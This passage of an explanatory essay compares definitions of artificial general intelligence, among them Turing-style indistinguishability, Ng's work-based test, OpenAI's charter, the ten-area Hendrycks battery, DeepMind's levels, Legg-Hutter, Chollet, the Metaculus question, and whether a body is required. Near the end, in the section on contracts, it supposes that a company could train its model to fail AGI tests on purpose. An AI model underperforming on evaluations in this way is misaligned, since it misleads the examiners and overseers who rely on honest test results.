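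"Average" also has to mean a typical individual, not an average of everyone's answers. Qwen responded to "beach" with "sand" all hundred times, and although "sand" is the most typical answer, no hundred people would all have given it.

### Speed, price and copies

According to an argument that circulated online around 2019, human-like general intelligence is nothing special because we already have plenty of it. There were about 7.7 billion people at the time, and you could hire many of them for less than two dollars an hour. People can learn new skills and teach them to each other. Hardly anyone thinks the world's main problem is a shortage of people, so it isn't obvious why adding artificial ones would change much. On this view, progress depends more on tools and materials than on extra thinking. People in the Bronze Age were clever enough to make steel, but they lacked the furnaces, mines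 and trade routes.

The usual reply is that a machine with an ordinary person's intelligence could differ from a person in speed, cost, number and ability to coordinate. A machine that thinks like a person but a hundred times faster could finish a year's work in under four days. Ten thousand copies of a model can begin a project with identical knowledge, while ten thousand new employees would spend months learning who does what. Doubling the number of workers usually increases output, though it may not double it.

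Recent mathematics supports the reply. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel, at a cost of $15 million, on work that helped solve part of another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. That is $1,500 per system, which at two dollars an hour would pay for 750 hours of a person's time, but not a research mathematician's. It would also be hard to find 10,000 research mathematicians at any price.

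The older argument still has some force outside mathematics, because faster thinking doesn't make steel cool more quickly or a clinical trial end sooner. But it is no longer plausible that a large supply of artificial thinkers would change little.

This creates a dilemma for the indistinguishability definition, because a machine's speed, price and numbers change its effects on the world and are not just internal details. The model that phones plumbers for a million households in a day is an example. If the definition counts the combined effect of all the calls, the model fails because of the differences that make it important. If it counts only one call at a time, the model can pass, but the definition ignores most of what would change when such machines became common.

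### Ways to repair it

The smallest change to the definition is to require that a system can imitate a human *when asked*. This arguably only spells out the word "can", and the Generalized Turing Test already works this way. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis would no longer count against Claude, as long as it could also imitate an ordinary person. But the definition would no longer describe how a system normally behaves, and it still wouldn't answer French's objection. An intelligent machine that developed without human contact would not know how to imitate a person, just as a jet can't imitate a seagull on request.

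A more drastic repair is to replace "indistinguishable from" with "at least as good as". A robot that always stops the leak would then pass against the plumber, the average adult and the child, and no system could lose its status by improving. This suits most practical purposes, but somebody has to decide what counts as better, which is easy for a leak but often not for a conversation. One association with "beach" may be no better than another. The original definition avoids this problem because its judge only has to notice a difference. The repair also needs a rule for a model that proves great theorems but can't reliably carry a plate to the dishwasher.

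Judges could settle what counts as better by saying which they prefer. The Strong Turing Test, from the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, relies on judges' preferences rather than their guesses about who is human. Under this rule, a machine doesn't need to hide its speed or knowledge, because a judge who wants a question answered will probably like a quick and correct answer.

Asking judges which reply they prefer doesn't guarantee that they reward ability. People can prefer a charming reply to an accurate one, particularly if they can't check the accuracy. The judges in the American games cared a lot about manner even though their job was to identify the human, and asking for their preference would hardly make them stricter. Preference works best when the judge has to live with the result, as a homeowner does with a repaired pipe.

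In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposes judging machines by their work. Ng, an AI researcher and educator, is not the Ng whose definition of intelligence uses a family of judges. In his Turing-AGI Test, the candidate is either a computer or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

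Ng thinks Turing's original test rewards the wrong things. He says the Loebner Prize showed that fooling judges required faking human typing errors, perhaps even more than it required intelligence. But he keeps what he considers Turing's best idea, which is that the judge can ask for anything. Developers can't tune their models for a job the judge has yet to invent, as they can, at least indirectly, for a published benchmark. The training period also tests whether the machine can learn, which a five-minute chat barely does.

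Ng considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but a machine could pass the test by doing well at the one job a judge happened to choose. A pass would be more convincing if several judges chose very different jobs. The test also sets a high bar by comparing the machine with a skilled professional. After a few days of training, many people would still do worse than an experienced call-centre operator, and we don't doubt their general intelligence.

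Ng's test also doesn't require a machine to seem human at all, so it may take calls in an obviously artificial voice if it handles them well. Nor does the machine need a body, because it works like a remote employee without a webcam. It could pass without being able to tighten the nut under the sink. Ng chose this deliberately because he thinks the public expects AGI to do most or all *knowledge* work, which doesn't usually include plumbing.

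## Other definitions, and whether physical action belongs in one

Like Andrew Ng's test, most well-known definitions of AGI leave out physical work. They also don't require a machine to seem human. They are based on paid work, mental abilities, success at reaching goals or efficiency in learning, and the same machine can count as AGI under one definition but not another.

### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) approves of economic value as a possible yardstick, but points out that some things we associate with intelligence, such as emotional sensitivity, may have no clear price. It adds that the law or public opinion might prevent a machine from doing a job it is able to do.

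OpenAI's charter doesn't explain what it means by "most" economically valuable work. A model that could do every office job but no manual job might meet the definition if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. The charter also doesn't mention physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include robots, because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but OpenAI could have closed the division without changing its definition.

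In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson counted jobs that machines *could* do, whether or not anybody had automated them, partly because he expected many of today's jobs to disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

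MIRI, the institute whose article described the coffee test, suggests running Nilsson's test as a series of vocational exams, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. It admits that this is a bit unfair, since probably no one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, but argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a whole lifetime to train for each. That may be true, but the test would then compare the model with a human who had hundreds of lifetimes to train.

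Profit is a cruder measure. According to a 2024 press report, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that the iPhone also generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Profit also depends on competition, so a model could stop qualifying as AGI because a rival released an equally good one for less.

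### A battery of mental tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests correlate. They test ten areas, each worth 10%, and a system has to score 100% to count as AGI.

| Area | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
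|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
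| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Recognising pictures, solving mazes | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Understanding speech, speaking naturally, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues' project website gives no scores for later models. The battery therefore can't yet show how close the models of late 2026 are to 100%.

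The zero for long-term memory storage has prompted criticism of how the total is calculated. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% for speed and zero for memory storage would still get nine points for its speed, and doubts that anything with no lasting memory is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises taking a simple average. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, but GPT-5 would then get zero overall, which seems too harsh for a system with full marks in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores. The problem affects partial scores and not the definition, since a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every area.

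The battery omits motor skill and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But the theory they started from does include physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in one version of it, and notes that the battery leaves out six physical or sensory ones, which include smell, touch and control of movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory and reaches nearly the opposite result:

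generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

With this formula, a flawless chatbot without a body can't score above 0.5. The theory evidently doesn't settle how much physical skill should count.

Hendrycks's battery tests some physical skills anyway. It measures reaction time and how fast a system can draw circles with a mouse, and it gives marks for a voice that sounds "natural and not robotic". The voice test is the closest the battery comes to Turing's standard.

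### Levels of ability

Morris and colleagues, who were at Google DeepMind, treat AGI as a matter of degree. They grade a system on its performance and, separately, on whether it is narrow or general. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. For the higher levels, they compare a system with skilled adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. To be rated at a level, a general system has to reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated ChatGPT "Emerging" in September 2023, and consider "Competent" the closest match to what most people have meant by AGI.

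The word "skilled" makes the standard higher than it looks. If one adult in ten can read music, the median music reader is better at it than 95% of adults. A typical person either lacks most skills or is much worse at them than the people who practise them, so few individuals would be "Competent" across most tasks.

The framework also lacks a list of tasks, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that it doesn't specify how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one. Two people could therefore apply it to the same model and disagree about whether the model is general.

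*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, addresses part of this problem. It proposes testing systems on ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, using tasks that developers haven't seen, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system's profile would show the percentage of those adults it beats at each faculty. One faculty, "generation", covers speech, text and motor movements, which the 2023 framework had treated as optional. The profiles published so far are hypothetical because tests for several faculties don't exist yet.

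### Reaching goals and learning skills

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter remove people from the definition altogether. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything, such as a board game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more.

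Suppose one environment needs a program of 3 bits and another needs 10. Performing perfectly in the first adds 2⁻³ = 0.125 to an agent's score, while doing so in the second adds 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A realistic kitchen would need an enormously long program, so performing well in that one kitchen would add almost nothing. An agent scores well by having methods that work across many environments.

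Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a related objection in the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argues that the formula ranks agents by their average success under one particular weighting of problems, so the winner isn't "universally" intelligent unless that weighting is objectively correct. Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure is also only asymptotically computable. A calculation can approach the true value but never finish, which makes the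 measure hard to turn into a test.

The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by learning. *Physical AI* (2026) summarises his 2019 definition as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to what a system already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two robots with the same initial knowledge learn to fold shirts equally well, but one needs 20 demonstrations and the other 20,000, they have the same skill but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

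In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up Go tomorrow, most people would bet on the faster learner, and the word "general" ought to cover games a player has yet to learn. Chollet's definition also has the odd consequence that a four-year-old might rank above an adult on learning efficiency alone. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children are fast and flexible learners but poor long-term planners.

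### Tests that include a body

A few proposals require physical action. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, suggested the "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a human university, takes classes as people do, and gets a degree. The test would cover years of learning and require the robot to find its way to lectures. But nobody would be trying to tell the robot apart from a human, and in many subjects its physical abilities would have little effect on its final marks.

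The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will arrive, and its question combines physical action with a Turing test. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a single system had to meet four conditions as of March 2026:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, pictures and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it.
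- "When equipped with appropriate actuators", it follows written instructions to build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a set of exam questions from many subjects.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

An earlier version, copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every exam subject. Under the March 2026 wording, a system could do badly in one subject and make up for it in others.

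This is the closest alternative to the indistinguishability definition when the "or" means "and". But it requires only the conversation to be indistinguishable from a person's, while the car just has to be satisfactory. One demonstration is enough, so a robot that fails nine times out of ten could still qualify. Sceptics object that developers could train a system for exactly these tasks without making it general. To prevent this, the rules require a unified system that can, for example, report its progress while it builds the car. That rules out four separate programs packaged together, but passing doesn't show that the system could do other physical tasks, such as cooking.

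In March 2026 the median forecast was September 2032. A Metaculus listing from later that year gives 8 November 2030, and the middle half of forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in their *Nature* comment that current AI is already generally intelligent. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they look for three increasingly demanding levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert problem solving and revolutionary discoveries. They find that language models have reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third.

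They think that requiring a body reflects a human-centred bias, and that people require one only of AI. We would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

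*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) replies to the view that a mind needs contact with a world outside its own symbols. It agrees that symbols need grounding, but argues that a digital agent can get this without being anywhere in physical space. A program that edits code, runs it and detects a crash has acted on something and received feedback it didn't control.

The critics' best arguments don't depend on human bodies being special. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, says that people who require embodiment often do so because they think general intelligence involves adapting to feedback from an environment. Many of them are willing to call some molluscs intelligent, so the charge of human bias seems unfair. Conner also thinks the examples of the alien and the brain in a vat show only that something without a body could be *intelligent*, not that it could be *generally*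 intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds another slip in the comment, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds Chen and colleagues' position inconsistent. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Controlling a body is one of the things human minds do. Since they chose a human standard, they can't fairly call it bias to apply that standard to movement. They could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but motor control would be a very large one, because people use it in everything from tying shoelaces to surgery.

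Hawking's case shows that a definition shouldn't require a working body, but the definition could still require the ability to learn to use one. Hawking had a working body until his early twenties, when his illness began to take away the use of his muscles. A chatbot has no muscles either, but it may also lack the know-how to use them. The phrase "when equipped with appropriate actuators" in the Metaculus question suggests a fair test for that know-how. Testers could connect the candidate to a body and give it time to practise, which a paralysed person also needs with a brain-controlled robot arm. GPT Astra's work in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't show whether language models can learn to use a body, because the researchers supplied ready-made skills for walking and grasping.

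The same distinction weakens Hendrycks and colleagues' reason for leaving out motor skill. Figure's robots did housework much better when their model had learned from videos of people. The improvement came from training rather than better motors, so physical skill is at least partly a capability of what Hendrycks and colleagues would call the mind.

Some researchers go further and argue that intelligence can't develop without a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) observes that all the agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. That observation is weak evidence, since those agents are also all made of living cells. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the view that a body's limits and energy needs are part of what intelligence is. It accepts that sensing and moving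 shape human concepts, but concedes that the evidence doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body. According to Johnson's summary, language models have also reached gold-medal standard in olympiads, which anyone who thinks a body is necessary has to explain.

History also helps explain why so many definitions leave out physical action. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Two of those five tasks are physical. Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, is that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks,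 and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

If Mitchell is right, researchers dropped physical tasks largely because robots were bad at them, but that doesn't show whether the tasks require intelligence. Morris and colleagues note that physical abilities seem to lag behind mental ones, and say they make a system more general but shouldn't be a prerequisite for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the exclusion unexplained, arguing that physical tasks are no harder to define and test than mental ones. They see it as a value judgement that ranks the mental above the physical. Robots' limitations are also becoming a weaker reason to exclude physical tasks. Scientific American lists folding laundry and twisting doorknobs as tasks most robots can't do, but robots have since folded laundry in unfamiliar homes and gone through doors with lever handles.

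Separate names would resolve the part of the disagreement that is only about words. *Physical AI* uses "physical AGI" for a system that can act effectively across many tasks, places and bodies and learn more when it doesn't know enough. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. But anyone who predicts that plain "AGI" will end most human work can't leave manual work out of the definition.

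### Four candidates compared

The table applies the indistinguishability definition and four others to the same candidates. It omits Legg and Hutter's formula because the formula produces a number with no pass mark. Chollet's definition has no pass mark either, but the table includes it because it can at least be used to tell which candidates learn.

The text model is a leading text-only language model of late 2026. The home robot does housework as well as a person but can barely hold a conversation. The paralysed person thinks normally, cannot move, and communicates through an implant that turns brain signals into text. The lookup-table machine is Block's original, which only exchanges text.

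| Definition | Text model | Home robot | Paralysed person | Lookup-table machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable in speech *or* action | Yes, in short chats | Yes, by results | Yes | Yes |
| Indistinguishable in speech *and* action | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Not if manual work counts | No | No | Not if manual work counts |
| 100% on the ten-area battery | No | No | No | No |
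| "Competent" AGI | Probably | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Some | Some | High | None |

The worst consequence of requiring both speech and action is that a paralysed person who speaks through an implant doesn't count as generally intelligent, because they can't act. Reading "can act" as "could learn to act, given a suitable body" fixes this, since the implant might one day control a robot arm. Without the implant, the person would have no effects through speech or action and would fail even this lenient reading. A definition based purely on effects can avoid this only if it includes what someone *would* do in better circumstances.

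The paralysed person fails two of the other definitions for reasons unrelated to paralysis. Nobody outperforms humans at most kinds of work, so no individual meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. The second requires matching the median skilled adult at most tasks, which few people can do. Both set a standard for machines that would be a strange way to define intelligence in people.

The battery's result is more surprising, because its designers meant to exclude physical skill. The person would still lose marks for reaction time, mouse control and a natural voice. The text model fails for a similar reason. It can't see or hear, so it can't score above 80% however well it reasons. A person who was both deaf and blind would face the same limit, although few people would accept that blindness or deafness reduces general intelligence. The argument about actuators and sensors applies to eyes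 and ears as well as hands, but the battery still requires sight and hearing.

The home robot meets the lenient reading of the indistinguishability definition if judges see only its finished work. But it isn't a "Competent" AGI, because Morris and colleagues' general category covers non-physical tasks. Their definition would therefore rank a robot that could cope with any household below a chatbot that could only write about households.

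The lookup-table machine does well under definitions that consider only performance. It could count as a "Competent" AGI because that framework deliberately ignores how a system works, and the table could contain replies that look like learning. Tim Maudlin raises the same objection to Chen and colleagues in the Daily Nous discussion. He adds that knowing a person produced an answer without help is relevant evidence, so it isn't bias to judge a machine's identical answer differently. Under Chollet's definition, the machine isn't intelligent, as most people would want, because it acquires no skills and all its abilities come from its programmers. But a judge has to know what the programmers put in, so the definition avoids Block's objection only because it isn't purely behavioural.

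### Choosing a definition for a purpose

The Metaculus question suits forecasters despite its odd mixture of tasks, because strangers can check whether its conditions have been met. Requiring several successful demonstrations would improve it. The battery would also work if somebody published new scores regularly. People who agreed about what a model could do would still argue about whether that amounted to "most economically valuable work."

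In a contract, profit has the advantage of being relatively easy to audit, though it is a poor measure of intelligence. The Metaculus rules would need changing for this use, because a credible statement from the system's own developers can settle the question, and they might gain from the answer. Indistinguishability would be even worse, because a company that stood to lose money when AGI arrived could train its model to fail every test by announcing that it was an AI. Independent examiners who set a list of jobs would be harder to manipulate, though the company could still train its model to do those jobs badly.

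For policy, the right definition depends on the danger. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. Lawmakers may do better to name the ability that worries them. Hendrycks and colleagues define AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and note that some of these systems could arrive before AGI. Nilsson's measure, the fraction of jobs that machines can do, suits employment policy if it includes manual jobs. Indistinguishability is most useful for laws on fraud and impersonation, where the harm comes from people mistaking a machine for a person.

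Researchers can use several definitions at once. A profile like Burnell and colleagues' shows which abilities are missing, Chollet's definition discourages simply training on more examples of the test, and Legg and Hutter's formula is useful for proving theorems about ideal agents. Whether a definition includes the body still matters because, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue, it influences which systems people build. A laboratory that tracks its progress only with the ten-area battery could spend years improving robot hands without raising its score.
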